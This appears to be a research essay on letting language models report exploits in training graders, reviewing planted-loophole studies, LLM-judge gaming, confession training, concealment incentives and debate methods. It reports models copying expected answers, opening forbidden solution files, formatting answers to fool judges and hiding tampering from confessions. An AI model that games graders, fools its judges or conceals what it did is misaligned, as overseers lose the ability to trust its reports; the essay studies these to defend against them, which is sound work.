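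The developer can estimate a, the chance that the judge accepts a report of a real exploit, by using tasks with planted loopholes, because it knows what a true report should describe. Checking a sample of rejected reports would not work well, because so few of them are true. In the example with one judge, 932 of the 1,000 reports are rejected and only one of those is true. Dearnaley suggests building a simple switch that can open a loophole in any of a large set of secured tasks, which would also let the developer compare a model's behaviour on the same task with and without an exploit.

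The developer can estimate what share of reports are true without checking each one, using a, the share of true reports the judge accepts, and f, the share of false reports it accepts. If the judge accepts a share q of all reports, the share that is true is (q − f)/(a − f). In the example, q is 6.8%, and the formula gives (0.068 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05), or 2%. When q is close to f, a small error in f changes the result a lot. If f were 6%, the same q would mean that only 0.9% of reports were true.

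#### Environments with planted exploits

Planted-loophole tasks also show whether a model reports an exploit or uses it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built a set of games and gave the model a small file system with a planted exploit alongside each one. In some games the file system contained the solution, and in others it contained the game's source code with a bug. In two-player games, a model could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. Software recorded any use of a planted exploit, so nobody had to judge the transcripts.

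Across twelve models, the average share of sessions with cheating ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The rate also depended heavily on the exploit, averaging 34.8% of sessions for using the bugs but only 3.8% for inserting text into an opponent's view. In separate experiments on three of the games, most models cheated more as the games became harder, and forbidding cheating reduced it but did not stop it.

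Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the same method to 89 computing tasks. They put each task's reference solution and tests in a folder named "admin", with a note explaining what the files were, and used software to log every access. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks when its prompt contained nothing about cheating. A general warning reduced this to 15.9%, and telling it not to open solution or test files reduced it to zero. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the general warning increased the rate from 47.7% to 59.8%. It still opened the files in 16.3% of tasks when told not to read the folder.

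These rates are lower bounds, since the software recorded only the planted exploits and a model could have cheated in some other way. A recorded access also doesn't show what the model did next. On one task, Claude Opus 5 read a test file containing the full reference solution, said so in its final message, and offered to redo the work without it. The log would have recorded the same access if the model had copied the file without disclosing it.

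To evaluate a reporting scheme, a developer would have to compare the logs with the reports and separate models that report an exploit without using it, models that use it and admit it, and models that use it without reporting it. Neither study offered models a reward for reporting, so the figures show only how often models take an exploit when they can't earn a reward by reporting it.

Planting only one kind of exploit isn't enough, because a model's rate of cheating can vary widely between tests. Four of the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench but on at most 2% of the tasks in EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on the tasks with the admin folder and least often on ImpossibleBench. A model could also learn to report the exploits a developer usually plants while continuing to use others.

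#### An impossible case and a judge that agreed less

Wahi accidentally found another way to detect cheating. In one set of 47 contract-review cases, one expected answer wrongly called a full stop in an ordinary opening paragraph a serious violation. No honest reading of the contract would produce that answer, yet the models passed all 47 cases. They had found files from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. Without access to files or tools, they passed 68.1%.

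An impossible case catches copying even by methods the developer hasn't thought of. A model could still avoid detection by failing that case on purpose.

Wahi also shows why a developer shouldn't measure a judge on the examples used to improve it. A judge of code quality matched the human reviewers' scores on 80% of the 15 repositories used for tuning, but matched the reference scores on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Since the full set apparently includes the 15, agreement on the other 39 would have been about 41%. Some of the drop may have come from the labels, because humans scored only the 15 tuning repositories and a model tuned to imitate them scored the rest. The judge also chose a score from 1 to 5, which leaves more room for disagreement than accepting or rejecting a report. Even so, a developer needs to estimate a and f from reports that weren't used to write the judge's instructions.

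### Training a model to fool the judge

Even careful estimates go out of date because training changes the reports. A commenter on the August proposal, *rlvr that rewards red teaming the training environment*, objected that using a model as the judge trains the reporting model to attack the judge. Any kind of false report that the judge accepts earns the reward and becomes more common, so f rises even though the judge hasn't changed.

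Experiments with other judges support the objection. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), every model eventually earned almost the highest possible score from the judge that trained it. A stronger judge that took no part in the training also scored the answers. Its scores revealed severe reward hacking when the training judge didn't reason before scoring, but rose along with the training scores when it did. This favours the long reasoning that Dearnaley wants from his judges. But the stronger judge was also a language model, so its scores can't rule out tricks that work on both judges.

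A model can find a judge's preferences without any change to its weights. In one of Wahi's systems, a language model rewrote another model's instructions to improve its score. It found that the judge favored certain technical terms, so it instructed the other model to include them in every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system got no better at finding faults in contracts. A false exploit report could similarly be more likely to pass if it sounds like a good security report.

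Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often a model writes a kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it. A developer could use this product to predict which weaknesses a model will exploit first, by sorting the false reports from secured tasks into kinds and calculating the product for each.

A judge's overall accuracy is a poor substitute for this calculation. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges, one 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers and the other 93.3%. On hard problems, models learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. When the researchers blocked the first exploit in two runs, another took hold only 10 or 20 training steps later than the first had. But in the main runs, each exploit took hold only after 234 to 804 rewarded answers. If the same is true of exploit reports, a developer who regularly checks accepted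 reports should have time to notice a problem.

#### Possible defences

Dearnaley's human check catches false reports that fool every model on the committee, unless they also fool the person. The reward has to wait for the person's decision. If the model receives it when the committee accepts a report, training still favours fooling the committee, whatever the person decides later.

Runnable evidence is a better defence because the model has to make the grader do something, not just give a persuasive explanation. In Wahi's system, a failed automatic check always overrides a model's approval. Automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 of about 50 rounds of changes. A model reviewer had approved six of those 13, which then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. A reporting scheme could follow the same rule by letting the judge reject a report whose demonstration worked but never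 accept one whose demonstration and replay both failed. The judge would still have to decide what the developer intended, and a model could still learn to mislead it about that.

Another option is to vary the judge. *AgentTune* (2026), which describes software for training models to use tools, picks the judge's prompt at random for each call so that the model can't adapt to a single one. This helps only if different prompts lead to different mistakes, and Hossain and colleagues found little sign of that. Varying the judge is also weaker than using a panel. If one of three judges always accepts a false report and the other two always reject it, picking a judge at random accepts the report a third of the time, while a majority vote always rejects it. A developer might do better to use the panel for rewards and reserve another judge for measurement, so that a growing gap between their verdicts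 serves as a warning.

Letting a model revise a rejected report also has a drawback, because the model learns more from each rejection about what the judge will accept. Wahi limits revisions to three attempts, partly for this reason. A single corrected pair, as suggested earlier for real flaws with wrong explanations, reveals less.

### After the verdict

#### An accepted report

Dearnaley wants a human security expert to confirm an accepted report quickly. The developer would then repair the task or withdraw it until a repair is ready. One large training run suggests that such repairs are practical at scale. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model for the company General Reasoning in 147 environments, each a collection of related tasks. During the run, the team made 305 fixes to 114 of the code repositories behind these environments, covering crashes and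 broken tasks as well as exploits. They examined between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts every one to three days and confirmed each finding in the original logs before acting on it.

The researchers found the exploits without reports from the model, but much of their experience would apply to a reporting scheme. When they closed one route, the model often found another. After they removed the original fixes from the history of one set of software projects, the model downloaded the project or the fix from the internet in 24 of 66 attempts. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, and the rest 0.05. Some of the new protections also blocked legitimate work. A developer should therefore expect further reports about a task after repairing it, and be ready to undo the repair.

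After confirming a report, a developer also knows what to look for in earlier attempts. Zarov and colleagues searched their logs for signs such as the model reading the grader's files, and for many attempts with exactly the same score. In one environment, the model had to write a program that runs WebAssembly, a low-level code format. A program that printed "error" every time scored 28.74, and 53 of 225 attempts ended with exactly that score. A count like this would help a developer decide whether the model had trained on enough attempts that used the exploit to justify returning to an earlier checkpoint. Dearnaley doesn't say how many attempts would be enough.

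#### A rejected report

After an occasional rejection, the model attempts the same task again without the option to report. This is reasonable if the report was false, but awkward if it was true and the judge wrongly rejected it. In that case, the model has found a real exploit that it can't report again and would be severely penalized for using. If the judge accepts 95% of true reports (a = 95%), this happens to one in twenty models that make one.

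The second attempt should probably start without the text of the first. In the games that Roth, Samanta and colleagues studied, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again later in the same session. A model that has just demonstrated an exploit may be similarly inclined to use it. The judges can still compare the new attempt with the old report even if the model can't see that report.

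For repeated false reports, Dearnaley suggests either a penalty, with its size calculated from the rewards, or temporarily removing the option to report. Removing the option stops the false reports, but it also leaves the model with no honest way to use any real exploit it finds in the meantime.

#### An accepted report that turns out to be false

If the human expert decides that the model tricked the judges, Dearnaley would consider the model very dishonest and might restart from an earlier checkpoint. A reader asked how a developer could punish the model after the update. Dearnaley replied that the developer could return to the last checkpoint before the deception, correct the score and continue from there. The alternative is to train the current model on an attempt by an older version of itself, and he was unsure how well that would work.

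Returning to a checkpoint discards more training when the expert is slow. If a run makes 100 updates a day and the expert takes two days, correcting one score means discarding about 200 updates. The run would make little progress if the developer did this for every mistake by a judge that accepts 49 false reports in every 1,000. A better policy is to correct the judge and keep the run going after an isolated honest error, and to return to a checkpoint only after deliberate deception or many similar false reports. Holding back the reward until the expert decides avoids discarding updates, but by then the model may have changed enough to make the delayed update less reliable.

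### Halting training and teaching the search

Stopping the run for every report would take even more time. Suppose each update uses 1,000 attempts, 1% of them end in a report, and a person takes 15 minutes to check each one. The checks take two and a half hours per update, or about a month of continuous work over 300 updates. If the person sees only the 6.8% of reports that a single judge accepts, the checks take about ten minutes per update on average. The August proposal suggests keeping spare tasks so that training can continue while the developer repairs the faulty ones.

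Another drawback, which is harder to measure, is that the scheme may teach a model to find exploits. The option to report exploits effectively prompts the model to look for them, and EleutherAI's models needed such a prompt before they learned reward hacking at an appreciable rate. A model might therefore discover exploits it would otherwise never have found. This also benefits the developer. The model's own attempts showed Zarov and colleagues many kinds of flaws that they had missed when reading the code.

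To test for this side effect, a developer could give the model tasks with planted loopholes and no option to report them, then compare how often it exploits them before and after training with the scheme. The prompts shouldn't mention exploits, because the test is meant to show whether the habit spreads to prompts that don't ask for it.

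## Claims a judge cannot verify

The check works well for the faulty sorting grader because both answers are plainly wrong, one expression separates them, and anyone can follow the explanation. Many exploits lack at least one of these features. In *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, Dearnaley suggests that a model might also classify the exploit it reports. The developer could then ask for different evidence when the usual pair of submissions can't work.

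| What is missing | Example | Evidence that might serve instead |
|---|---|---|
| A plainly wrong answer | A maths problem's number is also its answer | Change the number and see whether the model's answer follows |
| An agreed standard | Undeserved praise earns a higher score | A rule on praise, written by the developer |
| A small difference | Formatting throughout the answer persuades the grader | A script that formats many wrong answers the same way |
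| An explanation the judge can follow | A physics simulation contains an improper shortcut | A simpler claim about one visible result |
| A model that knows it is cheating | The model believes its own false word counts | A forced check, or a test of the model's reasoning |

### Exploits that give the right answer

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained small models on maths problems in which each problem's ID number was also its answer. Problem 48 asked how many ways a student could arrange seven books under certain rules, and the answer was 48. One model wrote several lines of reasoning that ended in 48 and never mentioned the problem's number. One line gave 2 × 2 × 6 × 4 as 48, although the product is 96.

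The answer is correct and the grader is right to pass it, so there is no counterexample. But a model could be making either of two claims, and the claim that the numbers give away the answers is much easier to check. The developer only has to compare the numbers with the answer key, and ten matches in a row would not be a coincidence, though one might be. This check also addresses Stiel's worry about honest solutions presented as exploits, because a model gets no reward for reporting a leak that doesn't exist.

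To find out whether a particular attempt used the leak, the developer has to change the number and run the model again. Wang and colleagues did this with a model trained on the leaked answers and another trained without them.

| Number shown with the problem | Accuracy, trained with the leak | Accuracy, trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 75.2% | 27.6% |
| None | 19.6% | 27.6% |
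| A wrong answer | 1.3% | 27.1% |

The first model had become worse at maths and would follow a wrong number almost anywhere it appeared. If the developer relabels problem 48 as problem 53 and the model answers 53, copying is by far the most likely explanation.

This method requires something in the task that the developer can change. A model might instead remember a published software fix from its earlier training, with no copy of it in the task. The developer could alter the fault so that the remembered fix no longer works, but the model might then fail only because the altered task is harder.

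### Preferences that nobody has settled

Developers often score open-ended answers with a reward model, which is trained on examples of what people prefer. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) reports that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often gave higher scores to answers with redundant spaces or invented content. In one example, which is close to a paired submission, the same answer appears twice, once with extra spaces between the words. The reward model scored the version with extra spaces higher, but a language model acting as judge did not.

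If two answers differ only in extra spaces and the reward model prefers the one that has them, a judge can accept the pair as evidence of an exploit even though neither answer is wrong, because nobody would defend that preference. Praise is harder to judge. Suppose a user shares a poem, and a reply that calls it wonderful scores higher than an otherwise identical reply that doesn't. The pair shows that the reward model favours praise, but not that the praise was undeserved, and some users do want encouragement. Two careful judges could disagree about whether this is an exploit without either making a mistake.

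Readers raised the same difficulty with Biddulph's "CHEAT:" prompt. He expected the prompt to work less well where people rate the answers, since flattery isn't obviously an exploit, and suggested asking the model to rate from 1 to 10 how unintended its strategy is. He also pointed out that the problem is hard to fix in this setting, because a developer can train a new reward model but can't necessarily stop human raters from liking flattery.

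The developer can make such reports checkable by deciding in advance what counts as a fault, for example, praise in the reply with no reason given. Without such a rule, an accepted report mostly reflects the judge's taste.

### Exploits spread through the whole answer

*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer questions, using GPT-4o as the grader. About 400 steps into training, the model's score on a separate set of factual questions jumped from about 5% to about 95%. But only 6.7% of the answers that GPT-4o marked correct contained the reference answer. The model had learned to fill its answers with headings, bullet points, bold text and phrases such as "Key context:". None of the other models or combinations of rewards in the project produced such a jump.

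These answers are plainly wrong, but no single line makes them pass. Suppose ten formatting features together raise a wrong answer's chance of passing from 5% to 95%, and each adds nine percentage points. If one submission has a single feature and the other has none, the first passes and the second fails in about 13% of trials. The report would then meet the rule described earlier, which requires this result in three of five runs, about 2% of the time. The best pair differing by one feature, such as six against five, would raise this only to about 16%. Comparing all ten features against none would raise it to 99%, but the two texts would then differ in almost every line, and the judge couldn't easily rule out a change in the content.

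The model could submit a short script that adds the formatting to any text. The developer would run it on twenty wrong answers from other models and expect about one to pass before the change and nineteen after it. The judge only has to read the script. This works because adding formatting is mechanical. If the exploit is instead a persuasive argument, no simple script can add the same persuasion to an unrelated answer, and a language model asked to do it might also correct the answer.

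### Explanations the judge can't follow

Suppose the task is to simulate a pendulum that swings without friction, and the grader checks only that the pendulum never gains energy. A crude simulation moves the pendulum in short time steps, and the small error in each step adds energy, so the simulation fails the check. Adding a line that slows the pendulum slightly at every step makes it pass. A judge who knows no physics may see nothing wrong with that line, especially if the explanation uses technical terms.

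The model can help by pointing to a result that anyone can check. For example, a pendulum without friction should keep swinging to the same height, so a person can tell that something is wrong if it stops after a minute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from code review. One model claims that a function returns the wrong value, and another defends the function step by step. The dispute narrows until it depends on which version of a library the production system uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

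In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of a judge. They concluded that experts can be justifiably 90% confident of many more answers than they can explain step by step to a layperson. An expert may rely on concepts learned from long experience, and an argument that avoids those concepts can be so long that even the expert would struggle to find a mistake in it.

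Reviewers of security reports already face this problem. Joshua Rogers, who reported a vulnerability affecting the browser company Opera, says that a reviewer at Bugcrowd, a company that screens such reports, rejected it for lack of a working demonstration. Rogers believed that the reviewer hadn't understood the report or tried to install the software, which is difficult to set up. This is only his account, and asking for a demonstration is reasonable. A developer checking an exploit can test it more easily than that reviewer could, because the task and its grader are already running.

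### When the model doesn't know it is cheating

Barak and colleagues found that confessions failed more often after confusion than after intentional misconduct. This may be because a model can report only what it has noticed, so a confused model may honestly describe its bad answer as a good one.

A small independent reproduction with Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, suggests how much confession training depends on checking confessions reliably. It used a version of OpenAI's word-count task, and a weaker 4-billion-parameter model graded the paragraphs. A script counted the words and rewarded accurate confessions, so the confession reward didn't depend on a fallible judge. Over 100 training steps, the confessions became more honest. The share of fully correct paragraphs rose only from 5% to 10%, while the share with false counts in brackets fell from 95% to 81%.

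The prompt in this reproduction told the model to put a word count after each sentence, so the model didn't discover the exploit itself. It wrote the number the task had asked for, perhaps without realising that it was wrong. Attempts to get a model of this size to cheat knowingly mostly failed. The reproduction therefore supports the claim that training can make confessions more accurate, but provides little evidence about whether a small model will confess to deliberate cheating.

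In a further test, models without confession training were asked to number every word before confessing, and most of the false confessions disappeared. Larger models were also more likely to count without being told. This suggests that the models had mostly failed to check their work, although the instruction to count may also have warned them that someone else would check it. A reporting scheme could likewise have the model test its submission on a new input before deciding whether it has anything to report.

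The reproduction also tested prompts that pressured the model to look successful. Telling the model that failed answers would count against it left its confessions about as honest as before. When it was told to claim full success regardless of the truth, about 3% of the confessions that should have admitted a failure did so. A developer should therefore ensure that nothing the model reads during the task can change its instructions for reporting.

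A model that knows what it did may still not say why. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model read that a score above 50% would prevent its release. After confession training, it often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues describe most of these cases as borderline. This weakness matters less for checking an exploit report, which doesn't need to explain the model's motives.

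#### Detecting a shortcut from the reasoning

Wang and colleagues developed a way to find cheating that a model doesn't mention. The method assumes that using an exploit usually takes less reasoning than doing the task. They cut off the model's written reasoning at various points, such as after the first 10% or 20%, and force the model to answer each time. For maths problems, they sample five answers at each point and record the share that earn the reward.

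This share usually stays low until near the end of the reasoning when a model does the task, but rises almost immediately when it uses a leaked answer. The method's score is the area under the curve of this share against the amount of reasoning. If the reward stays at 0 for the first 90% of the reasoning and then jumps to 1, the area is about 0.1. If it jumps after the first 10%, the area is about 0.9. The researchers suspect cheating when a response scores higher than the average for the same model before training.

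In one example, a model was asked how many irregular triangles the corners of a cube can form, and the problem's number gave away the answer, 24. Four-fifths of the way through its reasoning, the model had calculated −20 and called the result clearly incorrect. It then claimed to find a mistake and settled on 24. When the researchers stopped it after 10% of the reasoning, it already answered 24.

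The researchers compared this method with language models that read the full reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. The table gives their F1 scores (higher is better).

| Exploit | Model reading the reasoning | Early answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maths: the problem's number is the answer | 0.52 to 0.76 | 0.88 to 0.96 |
| Maths: the grader accepts any negative number | 0.39 to 0.83 | 0.88 to 0.96 |
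| Code: the prompt contains the solution | 0.05 to 0.16 | 0.59 to 0.65 |
| Code: the grader accepts any program containing "else" | 0.46 | 0.59 |

The ranges cover four small models for maths and two for the leaked code solution. The maths results are strong, but the code results leave many errors. All the exploits were artificial, and the researchers expect real ones to be subtler.

The method also assumes that the task requires long reasoning. A model that could solve a problem almost immediately would look as if it were cheating. Wang and colleagues found that models relied less on their written reasoning when they could guess from a list of options. If the model already cheated before training, the threshold would be too high. Training against the score could teach the model to delay its shortcut until the end, though the researchers didn't test this.

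A developer can tell from a high score that a model may have taken a shortcut, but not which one. To find out, Wang and colleagues sorted attempts into two groups by score and asked a language model how the problems in the two groups differed. It identified the leaked answers. It failed to do so when they grouped the attempts by the verdicts of the model that read the reasoning. The developer could treat the language model's answer as a report written on behalf of the model being checked, and test it like any other report.

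### Claiming that no exploit exists

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike argues that a person can judge a bug a model points out much more easily than they could find it. This is because the model's report gives the judge one place to look. But to confirm the claim "I found no exploit", the judge would have to consider every submission the grader might wrongly accept, which can be as hard as checking the task itself.

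Under Dearnaley's scheme, a model that reports nothing receives only the ordinary task score, so the judge has nothing to verify. OpenAI's confession method rewards a truthful statement that nothing went wrong. This removes the incentive to invent faults, but it requires the judge to distinguish true statements of this kind from false ones.

The developer will still want to draw conclusions when the model reports no exploit, particularly after repairing a task and getting no further reports. How much can be concluded depends on how often the model reports the exploits it could have found. Suppose 16% of tasks have an exploit, as Zhong and colleagues found in the benchmarks they searched. If the model reports 80% of these exploits, 3.7% of the tasks without a report have one. If it reports only 30%, the figure is 11.8%.

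Developers can use planted loopholes to estimate the reporting rate, but the estimate may be too high if natural exploits are harder to notice. A developer who measured 80% on planted loopholes when the true rate was 30% would underestimate the remaining exploits by a factor of three.

### When silence earns more than honesty

A reader of OpenAI's post described a case in which the confession reward might favour concealment. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge has only a 0.1% chance of noticing. If the model explains the tampering, the judge has a 5% chance of misunderstanding and marking the confession inaccurate. The model could instead admit a few trivial faults, which might earn full marks from a judge that misses the tampering.

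If a confession earns 1 when the judge approves it and 0 otherwise, concealment earns 0.999 on average and honesty earns 0.95. Earlier in the discussion, OpenAI's researchers had argued that a model that can't predict the judge perfectly is safer telling the truth, because it can provide evidence. The example shows that this isn't always so. A model earns more on average by concealing the tampering whenever the judge is less likely to reject that confession than an honest one, and here rejection is fifty times less likely.

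#### A bonus for the worst admission

The reader suggested a large bonus for the most serious true fault in a confession. In the example, a bonus of slightly more than 0.05 makes honesty the better choice. If the judge understands an honest account only one time in five, the bonus has to be about 4. The reader thought the bonus would probably work down to about this rate of understanding, which would cover most blatant cheating but perhaps not deliberate underperformance on tasks with vague standards.

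The bonus also brings back the incentive to invent faults. With a bonus of 4, an admission that the judge believes earns 5, while a model with nothing to admit earns about 1 by saying so. That model would gain by inventing a serious fault if the judge believed more than one in five such stories. So the bonus can work only if the judge accepts true admissions more often than false ones, which it may not do when the tampering is subtle.

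Dearnaley's reward of 1.1 for an accepted report is effectively a small bonus. If the judge has a 95% chance of accepting a report, reporting yields 1.045 on average, slightly more than the 0.999 from tampering that almost always goes undetected. Reporting loses this advantage if the judge accepts fewer than about 91% of true reports.

#### A stronger judge and heavier penalties

In reply to the example, OpenAI's researchers said they were exploring judges with more computation than the model they judge. With no bonus or penalty, a model benefits from honesty only if the judge notices concealed tampering more often than it misunderstands an honest account. Extra computation might improve both rates, but it can't reveal tampering that left no trace in what the judge sees. Runnable evidence directly reduces misunderstanding, but the rule of three results out of five still rejects about 2% of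 real exploits, twenty times the 0.1% chance that the judge notices the tampering.

They also planned a heavy penalty for leaving tampering out of a confession. In the example, the penalty has to exceed 49 times the normal reward, because the judge almost never catches an omission. If the judge also wrongly flags one honest confession in 2,000, the penalty has to be about 100 times the normal reward. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, no penalty is large enough. The model would also learn slowly from such a rare penalty, because even when all eight attempts in a group conceal tampering, the judge will catch at least one of them in only 0.8% of groups.

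The researchers added that a model can mention a problem without having to resolve it. If a request is borderline under a safety rule, for example, the model has to say so in its confession but needn't decide whether refusing was right. This should make honest accounts easier to accept. The allowance helps less with an exploit report, because the developer needs enough detail to repair the grader.

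#### Training on known cheats

Another reader proposed using tasks that can be cheated on in subtle ways the developer already knows about, so that the judge can always recognise an honest account and spot an omission. If the model can't tell these tasks from others, honesty would earn more reward than concealment in the example once these tasks made up about one in twenty cases of tampering. This seems the most promising suggestion because it needs neither an enormous reward nor a perfect judge for ordinary tasks.

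It depends on the model treating planted and natural opportunities alike. The first reader doubted that a model skilled at scheming would do so, since it might recognise a trap and confess only there. They were more hopeful about models of roughly human ability, which often apply what they learn about following instructions to new situations. Cheating rates varied widely between the tests described earlier, which is a reason to measure whether a model treats both kinds of opportunity alike rather than assume it does.

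### Learning what the judge will believe

Readers connected these problems with eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report the information it has when nobody can check the answer. The standard example is an AI system that guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and tape a photograph of it in front of the lens. The people would think the diamond was still there and reward the system, even if the system had information showing that it was gone.

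Training can't easily separate a model that tells the truth from one that predicts what the judge would believe. Both earn the reward when the judge is right, but only the second earns it when the judge is wrong. If a judge is right about 95% of confessions, a truthful model earns 95% of the possible reward, while a model that predicts the judge perfectly earns all of it. The judge's errors consistently push the model in one direction, so more training won't average them out. Barnes and Christiano also warn that rewards tend to favour answers that sound plausible to supervisors over the answers a model believes are best.

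An accidental example comes from *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which re-examined an experiment on training with human-style feedback. The models answered questions about stories, but the judge saw the question, the possible answers and an argument, but not the story, so it couldn't meaningfully reward correctness. It could still reward arguments that sounded convincing. In 86% to 88% of the examples, the model's own copy of the story was also too short to include the information needed to answer. Because of these two problems, the model could learn almost nothing except how to persuade.

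The problem may be less severe in practice than in the thought experiment. A real model has incomplete information about how the judge works, and people may judge unpredictably, so telling the truth could be easier than simulating them. Language models also start with some tendency to be honest, which training could strengthen. Other readers replied that this tendency has to start out much stronger, because training repeatedly favours predicting the judge when that differs from telling the truth. Nobody in the discussion had an experiment that would settle this.

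When an exploit report includes a demonstration, the model's answer has to pass the grader as well as convince the judge. A model that predicts the judge's beliefs can write a convincing explanation, but it can't make a sound grader pass a wrong answer. It could still mislead the judge on questions the judge settles by opinion, such as whether the developer intended a shortcut.

One reader saw confessions mainly as bug reports about training tasks. These reports could help developers remove some causes of dishonesty, even if they missed many faults in the model. This use requires far less than a general solution to eliciting latent knowledge, because a developer can benefit from each true report without knowing what the model has left out.

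### Is checking really easier than doing?

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth doubts that checking is generally easy, a view he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Wentworth argues that if he thoroughly researched any object in his house, he would usually find that it was worse than it should be in some way he hadn't noticed. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such faults. He expects the same problem when people delegate work to AI.

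His evidence is mostly his own experience, and he says that testing the claim properly would be expensive. A commenter had the opposite impression, that closer study of popular products mostly reveals clever features. But the argument requires only that important faults can stay hidden from the person checking, not that most products are bad. The graders in earlier sections that looked sound show that faults can stay hidden this way.

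Hidden faults are a serious problem when a judge must assess a claim that a grader has no exploits or approve a repair, but much less so when the model demonstrates an exploit, because the judge can see from the report where to look. But Wentworth's argument suggests that rewarding each accepted report will favour exploits that judges easily recognise. The model might report many of those and ignore exploits that are hard to explain.

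His other examples fail for different reasons:

- He can't define which refrigerator best serves his long-term values, so he couldn't check even a mathematical proof about it, because the proof might make wrong assumptions about what he wants. Reports of flattery have the same problem. A program that copies a results file doesn't, because everyone agrees that it hasn't done the task.
- A hundred workers each build one part of an expensive product, and the product fails. Nobody can tell which part was to blame without a costly investigation. An exploit report also has to identify a cause, but the developer can rerun the grader cheaply with one line changed.
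- A contractor delivers a large program. Stating exactly what it should do may take as much work as writing it, and proving that it has no security holes is harder still. Showing one hole may take a single input.

A related argument is that producing an example can be easier than checking one. Anyone can write a computer program that obviously stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it stops or runs forever. A critic replied that the checker can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a simpler one. A judge can do the same with exploit reports, though this means rejecting some true ones.

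The critic also argued that a correct claim about a security hole is easy to verify in practice, however hard the hole was to find, and asked for a counterexample. The reply was that counterexamples would be hard to recognise, because people would probably think a true claim was false if nobody could verify it. This is a fair reason not to rely on the record of confirmed exploits, which leaves out every true report that a judge failed to understand. Planted loopholes help because the developer knows those exploits exist, but they can't show how many natural exploits no judge would understand.

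### Arguments whose errors nobody can find

Wentworth's examples concern faults that people overlook. Barnes and Christiano found a harder problem, in which a person knows that an argument is wrong but still can't find the error. In their experiments, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal mistake that neither side knew how to find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

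Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number known to be the product of smaller primes, although nobody has found them. An honest debater can cite a test showing that the number isn't prime. A dishonest debater picks a suitable value X, claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it, and concludes that it has none. One of the two claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could also find the factors.

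Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, since the difficulty of finding factors is obvious. The arguments in their physics debates were harder to tell from honest ones. In their general recipe, the debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater assumes the claim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats. After many rounds, the argument rests on several false claims that sound reasonable.

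Spot checks may not help. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one fatal error, checking 20 steps at random finds the error 2% of the time. If the conclusion fails only when at least a tenth of the steps are wrong, the same 20 checks find an error in a bad argument at least 88% of the time. A judge can therefore trust a long argument after a few checks only if a small number of wrong steps wouldn't overturn its conclusion.

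A demonstrated exploit mostly avoids this problem. It may depend on forty conditions in the grader, which might take a long argument to explain, but one run tests them all together. The judge can see a wrong answer pass without knowing why each condition holds. A dishonest model could still use obfuscation to claim that a correct answer is wrong, supporting the claim with a long argument. This is another reason to ask for a counterexample that a script can check.

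If a model gives an open-ended argument that a grader is sound, or that a complicated shortcut breaks the spirit of a task, the judge may have to evaluate the whole argument. A second model rewarded for finding faults might detect that the conclusion is wrong but still be unable to locate the error in the argument.

#### What newer debate methods can do

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have made some progress on this problem in theory. In their method, one model breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another estimates the probability that each is true. The first model then has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong. If it has hidden an error so well that it can't find the error itself, it can't reliably do this and loses on average. A July 2026 revision of their paper corrected a mistake in the main theorem. The method rejects some correct arguments, because an honest model is sure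 to win only if its conclusion holds under small changes in the probabilities.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) simplify the method in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Suppose a statistical assumption is justified if a majority of the relevant papers support it, and a model claims that it is justified by listing two-thirds of them as support. If the assumption isn't justified, at most half of the papers can support it. At least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those listed, must then be listed falsely. An opponent who picks one listed paper at random has at least a 25% chance of finding one that doesn't support the assumption.

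If the model claims support from only 50 of 99 papers, one false listing could overturn the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50. The new method lets the opponent object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and the model then loses. Unlike the earlier method's guarantee, the new one holds for each question rather than on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

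The two sides can repeat this process on the chosen paper, dividing the claim about it into smaller claims until a person can judge one directly. Li and colleagues write ρ for the sensitivity of each division, which is 4 in the first example, the inverse of the 25% chance. After d divisions, the opponent has a chance of at least 1 in ρ^d of reaching a false claim. With three divisions this is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions give a 95% chance of finding a false claim. If each division produced 99 claims, a full check would cover about 970,000.

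They also prove that any method that uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers needs a number of questions that grows at least in proportion to ρ^d. If an argument fails whenever any one of its q steps is false, ρ equals q, and sampling spares the judge almost no checking. The claim that a grader has no exploits usually rests on an argument of this kind, since one overlooked flaw in the grader makes the claim false. Unless someone finds an argument that depends less on each step, the judge has to check nearly all of them.
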